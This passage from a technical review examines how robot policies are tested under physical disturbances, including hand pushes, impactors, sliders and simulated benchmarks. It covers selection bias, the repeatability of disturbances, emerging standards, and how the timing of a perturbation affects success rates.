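summed over all h and d. A scripted test fixes q in writing, and a free-form test does not.

Suppose a policy succeeds 90 percent of the time when a cup moves early in the reach and 30 percent of the time when it moves late. A cautious tester, who keeps a hand well away from the gripper, moves the cup early in 80 percent of runs and measures a success rate of 78 percent. A bolder tester moves it early in half of the runs and measures 60 percent for the same policy. More runs would not remove the 18-point difference, because each tester is correctly measuring success against a different mixture of disturbances.

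The policy also affects the mixture, because a fast policy may reach the cup before the tester has time to move it early. If evaluators also choose the tasks, the rate averages over their choices too.

Recording what the tester did shows part of this. If both testers had logged whether each move was early or late, they could have reported a rate for each and found that their results agreed. Logging captures only the differences that someone thought to record, and the rarer combinations would need many runs.

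### Runs that the judge leaves out

A free tester may also decide whether to interfere at all. Abolghasemi and colleagues trained their arm to pick up six objects and push four, with a red bowl and a white plate in both groups. They compared a standard policy with one that had learned to focus its vision on the object named in the instruction, a method they call task-focused attention. In the pick-up tests, the tester took the object away as described above. In the pushing tests, the tester created visual disturbances by waving one or two hands in front of the camera or putting other things in view, including a paper gorilla.

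A human judge watched each run and began the disturbance only if the robot seemed likely to succeed. If the robot was already clearly failing, for example because it had knocked the object out of reach, the experimenters stopped the run and left it out of the results. The policy with attention completed the task in 57 percent of the disturbed runs, and the standard policy in 5 percent.

Without disturbance, the two policies had succeeded in 64 and 43 percent of runs. The 64 percent, for the policy with attention, includes runs that went wrong from the beginning, while its 57 percent with disturbance does not. Abolghasemi and colleagues point out that the two rates are not comparable, so the 7-point drop doesn't show how much disturbance hurt the policy. For the black dumbbell, the same policy's success rate rose from 50 percent undisturbed to 60 percent disturbed, though taking the dumbbell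 away is unlikely to have helped the arm pick it up. With ten tries per object in the undisturbed test, the rise could be chance, but leaving out runs that were already failing would also raise the disturbed rate.

Dropping runs before disturbing the robot can greatly inflate the published success rate. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs with policy A, drops 40 because the robot is already failing, and disturbs the other 60. The robot recovers in 45 of them. The published success rate is 45 of 60, or 75 percent, although only 45 percent of all runs succeeded.

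Suppose policy B is steadier but recovers less well. The tester drops 10 of its 100 runs and disturbs the other 90, of which 54 succeed.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 100 | 100 |
| Dropped as already failing | 40 | 10 |
| Disturbed | 60 | 90 |
| Succeeded after the disturbance | 45 | 54 |
| Success among disturbed runs | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| Success among all runs | 45 percent | 54 percent |

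A recovers better, and B is more likely to finish the job. Someone choosing a robot for a kitchen where people get in the way would probably prefer B, but the 75 and 60 percent figures alone favor A.

Abolghasemi and colleagues have a good reason for dropping runs, since they want to measure recovery. A robot that never got near the dumbbell has nothing to recover from, and counting it as a failure would mix poor grasping with poor recovery. The conditional rate is right for that purpose, provided it is labeled as covering only runs that were going well. They describe it this way, but a reader who sees only the results table could easily miss that.

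Even with the label, readers can't tell how many runs the judge dropped, and Abolghasemi and colleagues don't report this number. If, for each object, the judge let through the same share of runs as had succeeded undisturbed, the policy with attention would have completed roughly 39 percent of all the runs it started, and the standard policy roughly 3 percent. The gap between them would shrink from 52 points to 36, which is still too wide for selection to explain. If the conditional rates had been 57 and 45 percent, the missing counts could have changed the conclusion.

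In *Pay attention!* the judge decides before the disturbance, so the outcome cannot influence the decision. If testers dropped runs afterwards because the push was "too hard" or "unfair", they would probably drop failures more often than successes. Deciding beforehand is much safer, although a judge who knows which policy is running may still be more generous to one policy than another.

A test like this would be more informative if, once the judge decided that a run was going well, a coin toss determined whether the tester disturbed it. The undisturbed runs would show how often the judge's predictions were right, and comparing the two groups would show how much the disturbances harmed promising runs. The tester would still choose the type and timing of each disturbance.

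Selection could have distorted the results of Lei and colleagues much less. Their towel-folding policy succeeded in all 300 undisturbed runs, so a tester would have had almost no failing runs to drop. The problem is most serious for policies that often fail even when undisturbed.

### Testers who learn from the robot

Free testers also learn from one run to the next. After seeing a robot drop a cup that someone had nudged from the left, most people would nudge it from the left again. In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (2022; published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2023), Weng, Castillo and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, this strategy is no better at finding failures on average than trying the disturbances in any other order.

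In their model, a run begins from a chosen state and applies a sequence of actions, such as pushes, that the tester fixes before the run. The tester can look at all earlier results before choosing the next run. Testers A and B have the same menu of starting states and actions but work through it in different orders, or with different probabilities. For any particular list of results g from m runs,

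Σ P(g | f, m, A) = Σ P(g | f, m, B),

where each sum runs over every possible robot f. The list g might be nine successes followed by a failure. Averaged over all possible robots, both testers are equally likely to obtain that list, so neither can expect to find the first failure sooner.

To see why, suppose there are two possible pushes, left and right, and a robot either stands or falls after each. There are then four kinds of robot: one falls after both pushes, one after neither, one only after the left push and one only after the right. If all four are equally likely, a tester sees a fall on the first run for two of the four, whichever push comes first. If the robot survives the left push, two equally likely kinds remain, and only one of them falls after the right push, so the tester has learned nothing about the right push.

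The general proof uses the same idea and adapts the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, which shows that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. In their proof, Weng and colleagues add one test at a time. Because every possible robot counts equally, the results so far don't favour any outcome for a run the tester has not yet tried.

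The theorem requires both testers to share a finite menu, and it does not count exact repeats of a run. Its strongest assumption is that every conceivable robot is equally likely, including one that withstands a hard push but falls over after a slightly softer one. Real robots are more orderly because they obey physics and engineers build them for a purpose. If robots that fall only after the left push were twice as common as the others, a tester would do better to start with the left push. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that testers rarely meet a true black box, and that practical success with adaptive testing doesn't contradict the theorem.

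An experienced tester can do better than a random script on real robots, but only by knowing something about the robots, and that knowledge may not carry over to the next policy. Weng and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated walking controllers for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Each run lasts up to ten seconds, and a force acts on the torso for one second out of every two. One controller is most vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, especially when the robot is walking slowly or backwards, while the other is most vulnerable to pushes from a different direction. A tester who learned to push from the rear left would find failures quickly with the first controller and more slowly with the second.

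Harder pushes are not always more dangerous. In one condition, where the robot was slowing down at 0.2 metres per second, the first controller survived a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell after one of 10 newtons. A tester who tried only the hardest push might have concluded that the robot was safe. The example comes from one simulated controller, so it doesn't show how often this happens on hardware.

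The theorem doesn't cover testers who react while the robot is moving, because different reactions can lead to different situations. Weng and colleagues studied this case on a simulated road, where the tester controlled the car in front and the tested car could brake or change lanes. They tried five driving rules for the lead car, with 1,000 runs per rule. Reacting to the tested car helped the tester find failures. A lead car that held its speed caused collisions in 3.9 percent of runs, and one that braked to a stop caused them in 5.1 percent. The rate was 16.4 percent for a lead car that could also wait in the next lane, cut in and brake, and 40.7 percent for one driven by a neural network that had learned to cause collisions.

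But the network missed some failures that the simpler rules found. In one run, the lead car started 10 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling 15 metres per second faster than the tested car. The simpler rule waited before cutting in and caused a collision, while the network cut in too early and the tested car stopped safely. Over the full range of positions and speeds, the tested car was safe against the network but not the simpler rule in 7 percent of situations, and safe against the simpler rule but not the network in 31.5 percent.

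For this reason, Weng and colleagues reject failure rates as a measure of how aggressive a tester is. They call one tester more aggressive than another only if every situation that is safe against the first is also safe against the second, and some situations are safe only against the second. By this definition, neither the network nor the simpler rule is more aggressive than the other, despite the large difference in their failure rates. The same may well be true of two people who improvise with a robot arm, which is a reason to use several testers even when one finds far more failures than the others.

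Checking safety in this sense takes many runs. To show with confidence 1 − β that a robot stays safe from all but a fraction ε of starting states, Weng and colleagues require at least

N = ln β / ln(1 − ε)

runs in a row that stay within the set of safe states. With ε at 1 percent and β at 0.01 percent, N is 917. On a physical arm, at two minutes per run including the reset, that would take about 30 hours. A laboratory that settled for 95 percent confidence and 50 runs could claim only that fewer than about 6 percent of starting states lead to trouble. The tester would also have to follow the same rule throughout, which a person who learns from each run does not do.

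The tester's learning also complicates comparisons between policies. If a tester spends a morning with policy A and an afternoon with policy B, the tester is more experienced when testing B. Alternating the two policies spreads the experience more evenly, but the tester may still have learned mostly about A's weaknesses. One remedy is to let the tester explore both policies in uncounted runs, then fix the set of disturbances before the counted runs begin.

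## How repeatable is a push or a displacement, by hand and by machine?

Even when testers fix the disturbances before the counted runs, the same instruction can produce a hard push in one run and a gentle one in the next. Few people have measured this variation on robot arms. The best evidence comes from balance tests on walking robots and clinical balance tests on patients.

For decades, researchers tested the balance of walking robots by shoving them, kicking them, poking them with hockey sticks, dragging them with ropes, and throwing yoga balls or swinging weights at them. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, argue that these methods make impressive demonstrations but poor tests. They propose three requirements for any device that delivers an impact:

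- It is adaptive if it works on many kinds of robot.
- It is repeatable if the same setting always produces the same impact, and a slightly different setting changes the impact only slightly.
- It is fair if the impact depends only on the device and its setting, whatever the robot does.

A push by hand clearly fails the second requirement and probably the third. The tester's hand tends to follow through if the robot gives way and stops sooner if it resists, so two robots can receive different pushes even when the tester tries hard to treat them alike.

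A swinging weight is more consistent, since its speed depends only on the height of the drop. But gravity limits that speed. The weight has to fall about 0.8 metres to reach 4 metres per second and about 5 metres to reach 10. Weng and colleagues also consider it a poor fit for large or moving targets.

Simulated pushes repeat exactly, but Weng and colleagues criticise them as unrealistic. A simulated force often keeps pointing in the same direction while the robot's body turns, and it follows an idealised pattern over time. A laboratory can't reproduce such a force on a real robot, because the robot's motion affects how long contact lasts.

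### Hitting a humanoid with a measured weight

Weng and colleagues instead used a linear impactor, which drives a weight along a straight line into a target. Injury researchers had already used the same machine on crash-test dummies and hockey helmets. Compressed air drives a 6.4 kg ram with a face of about 15 by 10 cm, and the operator sets its speed by adjusting the pressure. Between 1.5 and 4.4 metres per second, the ram's peak speed rose linearly with the pressure, and the measured speeds stayed within 0.1 metres per second of that line, an error of at most 2.5 percent at 4 metres per second.

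Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, walked in place while the ram hit it from the front, 99 cm above the floor. Weng and colleagues tested three controllers on the same robot. The first used a simplified mathematical model of walking, the second a policy trained by reinforcement learning to plan the robot's movements, and the third was an earlier version of the manufacturer's controller.

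For each controller, the operator started at a pressure of about 50 pounds per square inch and raised it gradually, up to a maximum of 95. To protect the hardware, testing of a controller ended if the robot fell twice in a row. The learned controller received 9 impacts, the model-based one 13 and the manufacturer's 14.

Much of the test was still manual. An operator guided the robot to its spot in front of the ram. The manufacturer's controller makes the robot stand still when the commanded speed is zero, so the operator sent small speed commands to keep it stepping. A rail above the robot held it loosely and stopped it from hitting the floor, so Weng and colleagues had to judge from the operator's observations and the recorded motion whether it would have fallen. A second laboratory using the same impactor could therefore judge some falls differently.

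The error of 0.1 metres per second also applies to the ram's peak speed, which it reaches shortly before contact. The delay between peak speed and contact varies because the robot drifts a little as it steps. It averaged 0.018 seconds for the manufacturer's controller and 0.072 seconds for the model-based one. At 3.5 metres per second, the ram covers about 6 cm in the shorter delay and 25 cm in the longer, and its speed can change before contact. Weng and colleagues therefore distinguish the peak speed from the speed at contact, which is the better basis for comparing controllers.

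### Why control momentum instead of force?

Many simulated tests describe a push by its force in newtons. Weng and colleagues argue that a fair impact test should instead control momentum, which is mass times velocity. The ram at 4 metres per second carries 6.4 × 4 = 25.6 kg·m/s. If the robot brings it to a stop in a time T, the average force between them is

F = mv / T.

The average force is 1,280 newtons if the ram stops in 0.02 seconds and 640 newtons if it stops in 0.04 seconds. The stopping time depends on the robot's posture, its stiffness and how its controller reacts. In the Digit experiments, the ram slowed down faster against the manufacturer's controller than against the model-based one, especially at high speeds, even though the robot and the padding were the same.

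Suppose a protocol called for an average force of 640 newtons, and one robot stopped the ram in 0.04 seconds while another stopped it in 0.02 seconds. The operator would have to hit the first robot at 4 metres per second and the second at 2 metres per second. The report would list the two tests as equal, even though the second robot received half the momentum.

The operator can assign the ram's momentum just before contact, because it doesn't depend on the robot. The robot may receive a different momentum, because the ram sometimes rebounds. If the 6.4 kg ram arrives at 4 metres per second and rebounds at 0.5, the robot receives 6.4 × 4.5 = 28.8 kg·m/s, an eighth more than the ram's momentum before contact. In the terms used earlier, the momentum before contact is the assigned perturbation and the momentum transferred is the realised one. A log of the ram's speed throughout the contact gives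 both.

Momentum doesn't fully describe an impact. A 3.2 kg ram at 8 metres per second has the same momentum as a 6.4 kg ram at 4 metres per second, but twice the energy. To repeat an impact, another laboratory would need to know the mass, speed, contact height and padding. Weng and colleagues fixed a foam block to the ram and another, 5.4 cm thick, to the robot.

They report that the model-based controller was the most effective of the three and withstood 26.4 kg·m/s, about the same as an Olympic boxer's average straight punch. They call the comparison loose because details such as the impact material differ.

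### Nearly identical impacts with different outcomes

With the learned controller, Digit recovered from an impact at 3.214 metres per second and fell after one at 3.216. The difference of 0.002 metres per second is a fiftieth of the machine's error, so the two impacts were effectively the same.

With the manufacturer's controller, Digit fell after an impact at 3.89 metres per second but recovered from one at 4.23. The difference is more than three times the machine's error, so that error can't explain why the robot survived the harder blow. The paper describes a third impact, at 4.26, inconsistently, but it includes recordings of the robot's motion for the other two. The simulated Cassie robot similarly survived a 20-newton push but fell after a 10-newton one.

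One likely cause is the phase of the robot's step when the ram hits. Digit might be standing on its left foot with the right foot rising, or have both feet on the ground. Weng and colleagues recorded this phase but chose not to control it, because they treat it as part of the robot's own variability and consider it unfair to force every controller into one phase at impact. Sensor noise and controller delays vary too.

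Even if a machine delivered every impact at exactly the same speed, the robot might fall after some impacts and stay up after others, so a tester needs many impacts to estimate the probability that it stays up at that speed. If one controller falls after 30 percent of impacts at some speed and another after 50 percent, a laboratory would need about 90 impacts per controller to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Digit study had 36 impacts, spread over three controllers and many speeds. Weng and colleagues call it preliminary and list more tests and a more rigorous statistical analysis as future work.

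Stopping after two consecutive falls protects the robot, but it also makes the results depend on luck. A controller that falls after 40 percent of impacts in some range of speeds has about an even chance of getting through six impacts without falling twice in a row. If a laboratory tested two identical controllers this way, it could easily stop one early and go on to much harder impacts with the other.

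Ranking controllers by the hardest impact they survived would be just as fragile. The manufacturer's controller survived an impact at 4.23 metres per second with a momentum of about 27.1 kg·m/s, slightly more than the figure reported for the model-based controller. It would therefore rank first because of a single recovery. An estimate of the speed at which the robot falls half the time would be more stable, because it uses every impact.

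### How consistent are people?

The pull test, a standard neurological test for Parkinson's disease, closely resembles shoving a robot. An examiner stands behind the patient and tugs the shoulders backwards, hard enough that the patient has to take a step. The examiner scores the recovery from 0, for one or two steps, to 4, for a patient who can barely stand unaided. The instructions specify the type of disturbance and its intended effect but leave the force to the examiner.

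Jansen, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Presence and origin of variability of the pull test and push-and-release test*, measured how much the pulls vary. Three trained examiners each pulled 50 patients three times. The patients also stood on a treadmill that jerked into motion five times with the same programmed acceleration. The researchers tracked markers on the body with cameras and used the movement of the breastbone after a quarter of a second as the size of the disturbance.

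| | Pull by hand | Treadmill |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances per patient | 9 | 5 |
| Average movement of the breastbone | 2.8 cm | 2.6 cm |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 cm | 0.4 cm |
| Smallest and largest movement | 0.2 and 12.1 cm | 1.8 and 4.1 cm |
| Average gap between a patient's smallest and largest movement | 3.3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Patients whose score varied at all | 56 percent | 78 percent |
| Patients whose score varied by 2 points or more | 30 percent | 18 percent |

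The averages are almost equal, but the spread was four times as large by hand. Part of the overall spread comes from differences between patients, since the same tug moves a heavy person less. The gap within each patient excludes those differences and is still almost five times as large by hand. Nine trials tend to produce a wider gap than five, but only by a factor of about 1.3 for normally distributed values.

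The pull test is not very repeatable for a single examiner, and it is less reproducible across examiners. The median gap was 1.2 cm between three pulls by one examiner and 1.9 cm between the first pulls of three examiners on the same patient.

Pulls that are too weak can hide instability. In some trials the breastbone moved less than 1 cm. Jansen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which raters judged 51 of 66 pulls by 25 experienced examiners to be too light. In three clinical trials, more than half of the patients whom clinicians recorded as newly unstable tested normal at a later visit.

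To see how this variation would affect a robot test, suppose robot A falls if a push moves its chest more than 4 cm, and robot B falls if a push moves its chest more than 2 cm. Suppose also that the displacements follow bell curves with the averages and spreads in the table. The treadmill would almost never topple A and would topple B in 93 percent of trials. Pushes by hand would topple A in 23 percent and B in 69 percent. The gap between the robots' fall rates would shrink from 93 percentage points to 46, even though each robot's threshold stays the same.

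In this example, the hand pushes show that a strong push can topple robot A. The machine test doesn't show this because it uses only one setting, which is a reason to run the machine at several. But a tester who had not measured the hand pushes couldn't tell whether A fell because the pushes were strong or because the robot was unreliable.

The treadmill delivered consistent disturbances, but more patients had varying scores on it than with the examiners, mostly because the session always started with a treadmill trial and people react differently to the first disturbance. With that trial excluded, scores still varied for 54 percent of patients, about the same share as with the examiners. Large swings were rarer on the treadmill, with only 8 percent of patients varying by 2 points or more. Standardising the disturbance thus removed many of the extreme disagreements, but the patients' own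 variability remained, much as Digit's did with the impactor.

The two methods also disturb the body differently. A pull moves the shoulders first, while the treadmill moves the feet. Jansen and colleagues found that the breastbone moved about as far in both cases, but the centre of mass, estimated from markers on the pelvis, moved an average of 0.6 cm after a pull and 2.6 cm on the treadmill. A machine can therefore be far more repeatable than a person without closely reproducing the disturbance the person applies.

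*Precision Balance Assessment in Parkinson's Disease* (2024) presents a way to measure the pull test with a single depth camera. Jansen and colleagues mention its finding that differences in how examiners pulled did not affect how patients performed. Variation in pull strength may rarely change the score if most pulls are well below or well above a patient's limit, and it matters most for patients, or robots, close to their limit.

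Pérez-Sánchez and Grandas (2019), in *Early Postural Instability in Parkinson's Disease*, used controlled pulls from a machine to find the force that brought people to the backward limit of their balance. It averaged 98 newtons in 64 healthy people, 71 in early-stage patients and 38 in later-stage patients. The standard deviations were about half of each average, so a single standard pull would be far too weak for some people and far too strong for others, even within one group.

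### Measuring each push as it happens

A hand push is easier to interpret if the tester knows how strong it was. In *Development and Evaluation of BenchBalance* (2021), Bayón, Delgado-Oleas and colleagues describe a hand-held pusher that measures each push and signals to the experimenter whether it was acceptable. They built it for EUROBENCH, a European project that tests wearable robots such as exoskeletons.

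The pusher weighs 1.2 kg and contains a force sensor and an orientation sensor. The person receiving the push wears a vest with 30 optical-fibre sensors that register where it landed. The protocol has 16 combinations of strength and location, on the back, chest, sides and shoulders, and a push counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The peak force is within a band around the target, which is 8 percent of the combined mass of person and exoskeleton for a weak push and 16 percent for a strong one, plus or minus 2 points.
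- The push lasts between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds.
- Its direction is within 30 degrees of perpendicular to the body.
- It lands on the right part of the vest.

If a push fails any condition, the software alerts the experimenter, who repeats it until the software has accepted five pushes for that combination. One experimenter learned to use the system in less than 10 minutes and completed the protocol, which requires 80 accepted pushes, in less than 20 minutes.

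This keeps the experimenter's flexibility and removes the worst pushes, but the bands are wide. If two pushes have the same shape over time, the momentum each delivers is proportional to its peak force times its duration. A weak push at 10 percent for 0.5 seconds therefore delivers about four times as much momentum as one at 6 percent for 0.2 seconds, though both count as weak. It also delivers nearly twice as much as a strong push at 14 percent for 0.2 seconds. The pusher already calculates and displays the momentum, so the software could limit it too.

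The system records 30 readings per second, so an accepted push produces at least six. That is enough to measure a shove, but a blow lasting 0.05 seconds would produce only one or two readings, which could easily miss its peak. Measuring kicks or collisions would require much faster recording.

Repeating rejected pushes could also introduce a bias like the one from dropped runs. The force on the pusher depends partly on how the robot moves. If a robot stumbles away from the first touch, contact may end in less than 0.2 seconds. The software would then reject the push, the tester would repeat it, and the stumble would be missing from the results. Reporting how often the robot fell during rejected pushes would reveal this bias. The impactor avoids it because the operator can judge each impact by the ram's speed before contact.

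Bayón and colleagues also chose not to push until the person fell, because of the danger. They measured how far the body swayed and how long it took to recover, which gives more information per push than recording only whether the person fell. They tested one healthy participant, with and without an unpowered exoskeleton, so the study shows that the method works but not that two experimenters would get the same results. According to the University of Twente's *BenchBalance* page, the system can also be used with humanoid robots.

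Some disturbances are easier to measure than a push. In push-and-release, another clinical test that Jansen and colleagues studied, the patient leans back against the examiner's hands and the examiner suddenly lets go. The size of the disturbance depends mainly on the angle of the lean, which the examiner can check before letting go. In the study, the angles ranged from 0.4 to 16 degrees because the examiners judged them by eye. A tester could likewise measure how far a robot arm is held from its path before releasing it.

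### Moving an object with a slider

Testers of robot arms more often move an object than shove the arm. Moving the arm itself is the easiest to repeat because its own motors make the movement, as when Zhang and colleagues replay recorded joint displacements. To move an object, Park, Ha and colleagues (*Spatial Attention*, 2026) mounted a red cube on a camera slider, a motorised rail used for smooth tracking shots. A Franka arm had to grasp and lift the cube while the slider moved it sideways at constant speed.

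Each policy ran 10 times with the slider at each of five angles to the robot, for 50 runs per policy. The standard policy, which always carried out eight steps before taking in a new image, succeeded in 42 percent of runs. A version that took in images more often in delicate phases and less often otherwise succeeded in 92 percent, although it averaged about the same number of steps per image.

The slider meets Weng and colleagues' fairness requirement at least until the gripper touches the cube. It doesn't slow down when the arm comes close, as a person might to protect their fingers. Its steady speed also matters for this test because Park and colleagues attribute most of the standard policy's failures to the cube moving while the arm carried out old commands.

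Suppose a robot takes in a new image every 0.8 seconds, as the xArm6 did, and its gripper has 2 cm to spare on each side of the cube. If the cube moves at 2 cm per second, it travels 1.6 cm between images and the gripper can still close around it, but at 10 cm per second it travels 8 cm and the gripper misses. A person who moved the cube by hand and drifted between these speeds would be running two different tests.

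Park and colleagues say only that the speed was constant, so another laboratory with the same slider couldn't be sure of reproducing the test. They also give one success rate for all five directions, although a cube moving along the line of the gripper's fingers may be much harder to grasp than one moving across it. All the physical runs used a moving cube, so neither policy has a physical baseline with a stationary one.

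The slider produces continuous motion, which is a different disturbance from a sudden jump. In simulation, Park and colleagues moved the object when the gripper came within a set distance, and the adaptive version improved success by 0 to 16 percentage points, depending on the task and the policy. The gain on the physical robot was much larger, at 50 points, but with only one real task, we can't tell whether the continuous motion, the hardware or the choice of policy accounts for the difference.

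For a sudden move, the same slider could carry the cube 10 cm on a signal and stop. A second robot arm could also move the object. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, gives a repeatability of 0.1 mm for the Universal Robots UR5, an ordinary industrial arm. The object might still slip or rock when the slider or arm starts and stops, so the tester should measure where the object ends up as well as where the machine went.

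### Where the standards are

The standards organisation ASTM International opened a work item on 22 June 2023 called *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (ASTM, 2023; WK86916). It covers test methods, terminology and specifications for robots that have to stay upright when disturbed. Its technical contact is Bowen Weng, the first author of the impactor study. In an announcement that July (ASTM, 2023), Weng said the aim was to measure whether a robot can walk without falling over, so that it can work safely around people.

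ASTM work item WK86916 has not yet become a standard. Norton, who chairs the ASTM committee responsible for it, still listed it as a work item in an October 2025 talk that also showed the informal "kick test" and "hockey stick test". ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* page lists no active standards and only this proposed one. Its entry shows no ballot, the vote by which committee members would approve a draft.

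A second ASTM item is more relevant to robot arms because it concerns disturbed objects. WK92144, which ASTM (2024) opened on 3 September 2024, describes how to disturb the workpiece while measuring the performance of a mobile manipulator, an arm on a moving base. Its example device is a workpiece agitator, for which the inventors have filed a provisional patent, and ASTM has asked for information about alternatives. In the November 2024 announcement, Omar Aboul-Enein, the item's technical contact, gives the example of heavy equipment passing by and unsettling a robot arm at work. Norton's October 2025 list also includes it as a work item. It would standardise one kind of disturbance, which differs from a person moving a cup out of the way.

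In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed the *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, which would combine basic tasks in walking, handling objects, and working in confined spaces, mostly drawn from existing NIST test methods. NIST's description mentions no pushes, moved objects or other disturbances. NIST plans to build a limited number of test rigs, give them to American manufacturers and regional test centres, and publish the designs. It is still looking for partners and asking them which tasks to include. In The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026), ASTM's robotics director, Aaron Prather, complains that the industry has no agreed way to measure what humanoids can do and that marketing videos have filled the gap.

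NIST uses machine-made disturbances in its tests for underwater robots, where water pumps on both sides of the apparatus push the robot continuously while it works. The humanoid benchmark could include something similar, since its rigs will be identical and the designs public.

Other standards for walking robots leave the same gap or are still in progress. IEEE (2025) notes that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. ISO has started on safety requirements for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, according to Prather in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

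China has published its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报, 2026), a Beijing Daily interview with one of the drafters, lists a walking speed of at least 1 metre per second, a success rate of at least 90 percent for grasping rigid objects and 85 percent for soft or fragile ones, and the ability to move 15 kg loads. It gives no figures for pushes or for objects that move during the task. One of the standards specifies a simulated test platform with the same scenes and rules for every manufacturer, and a scripted disturbance would be easy to add to it.

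## Does the moment of the perturbation change the result?

A motorised slider can move a cup the same distance at the same speed in every run, but someone still has to decide when it starts. If the cup moves just before the gripper closes, the arm has less time to correct its path and may still have movements queued from before the change. But the arm has also covered most of the distance to the cup. A late change can therefore be harder or easier for a policy than an early one.

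To measure the effect of timing, a laboratory would have to make the same change at two moments and keep everything else the same. No test on a physical robot has done this with a matched control. Zhang, Liu and colleagues jolted their xArm6 at three stages of a motion, but six or seven pairs per stage are too few to compare the stages. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) presents a model that estimates a robot's progress from camera images. The paper includes a recording of a person shifting the target board while a robot approaches it. The robot misses, realigns itself and completes the insertion. One recorded run can't show whether moving the board earlier would have changed the result.

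The evidence on timing comes from simulation, where software can repeat a run exactly up to a chosen moment and then change what happens next.

### Changing the world after identical actions

The LIBERO-MAX benchmark by Zhang, Jin and colleagues first records a policy's actions as it attempts a task undisturbed. The software then restores the starting state and replays those actions until the gripper first comes within 18 cm of the relevant object. It then makes one change and returns control to the policy, which keeps any actions it had queued. The change can be a new position for the target or its destination, a shifted camera, noisy images, different lighting, different colours, five extra objects or an obstacle. It stays in place until the run ends.

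All 14 policies did worse after a change, with success rates falling by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, but it succeeded in only 26.1 percent of the undisturbed runs, so its rate had little room to fall. It failed 56.1 percent of the cases it had previously completed, compared with 20.8 percent for MolmoAct2. Moving the target or destination lowered success rates by 21 to 52 points, depending on the policy, while changes to lighting, colours and clutter lowered them by 1 to 16.

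Actions queued from an old image are an obvious possible cause of failures after a change. Zhang, Jin and colleagues varied the number of actions that four policies carried out between images. At all 18 settings, success was still 11 to 23 points lower with a change than without one. One policy, X-VLA, did better with fewer images. Its success rate after a change rose from 10.8 percent with a new image every two actions to 39.2 percent with one every 16.

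These comparisons show that a change during a task harms performance, but they don't isolate the effect of its timing. A cup in an awkward new position might be just as hard to grasp if it had been there from the start. For one kind of change, the camera shift, Zhang, Jin and colleagues added a third run in which the camera had already shifted when the policy received its first image. They tested X-VLA, π0.5 and HiMem-WAM (which also learns to predict how the scene will develop) on the same 1,000 cases each.

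| Policy | No change | Camera shifted before the start | Camera shifted mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 percent | 1.3 percent | 12.4 percent |
| π0.5 | 79.5 percent | 51.3 percent | 55.3 percent |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 percent | 68.8 percent | 72.6 percent |

All three policies did better when the camera shifted mid-task than when it shifted before the start. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded both without a shift and with a mid-task shift, but failed when the camera shifted before the start. In 74 of those failures, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object. This suggests that the original view helped the arm get close, and that once there it could finish the task from the new view. The advantage also held for milder shifts. With a shift a quarter as large, X-VLA succeeded in 36.0 percent of cases when the shift came before the start and 51.7 percent when it came mid-task.

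A later shift was not always easier. In 84 cases across the three policies, the policy succeeded undisturbed and with the early shift but failed with the mid-task shift. In 13 of these, no old actions remained in the queue at the time of the shift, so stale actions can't explain every failure.

This control has two weaknesses. A camera shift before the first image affects every movement the policy makes, so the arm's whole path differs between the early-shift and mid-task runs. The control also covers only one kind of change.

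### Three runs with a shared history

CALVIN-MAX, the benchmark by Pakdamansavoji, addresses both problems. It builds on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a policy carries out five instructions in a row, such as stacking a block or turning off a light. Each instruction has a limit of 360 steps, and the sequence ends at the first failure. A case makes one change during one of the instructions, and the software runs it three times:

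- In the Base run, nothing changes.
- In the Pre run, the software replays the Base actions up to the start of the affected instruction. It makes the change there, before the policy begins that instruction.
- In the Mid run, the software replays the Base actions until the robot is partway through the affected instruction, then makes the same change.

If the change moves a block, the block ends up in the same place in Pre and Mid. The two runs also share every action from the earlier instructions. They differ only in whether the policy began the affected instruction before or after the change. The loss then splits exactly into two parts:

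Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

The left side is the total effect. Pre − Base is the effect of working in the altered scene from the start of the instruction, and Mid − Pre is the effect of timing. The equation holds when all the terms use the same set of cases, because the two Pre terms cancel.

Suppose policy A succeeds in 90 percent of Base runs, 78 percent of Pre runs and 84 percent of Mid runs, and policy B succeeds in 90, 88 and 84 percent.

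| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the changed world | −12 points | −2 points |
| Effect of timing | +6 points | −4 points |
| Total effect | −6 points | −6 points |

A test with only the Base and Mid runs would show the same loss for both policies. But A has trouble with the altered scene, and its progress before the perturbation offsets half of the loss. B handles the altered scene well but has trouble adjusting in the middle of a motion. A's developers might add more varied scenes to its training, and B's might make it react faster.

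The effect of timing combines opposing factors. In the Mid run, the policy benefits from the progress it has already made, but it has fewer steps left and may still be carrying out actions it chose before the perturbation.

### What ten policies lost

Pakdamansavoji used 672 cases to form hypotheses, then fixed the analysis before running each of ten policies on 1,526 new cases. Of these, 1,377 used the same eight kinds of change as LIBERO-MAX. The rest involved pushing the arm or making a held block slip from the gripper.

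Across the eight shared kinds of change, every policy's success rate on the affected instruction fell by between 4.4 and 9.9 points. On average, the policies succeeded in 69.9 percent of Base runs, 60.5 percent of Pre runs and 63.0 percent of Mid runs. The changed world lowered success by 9.3 points, and introducing the change later reduced that loss by 2.4 points.

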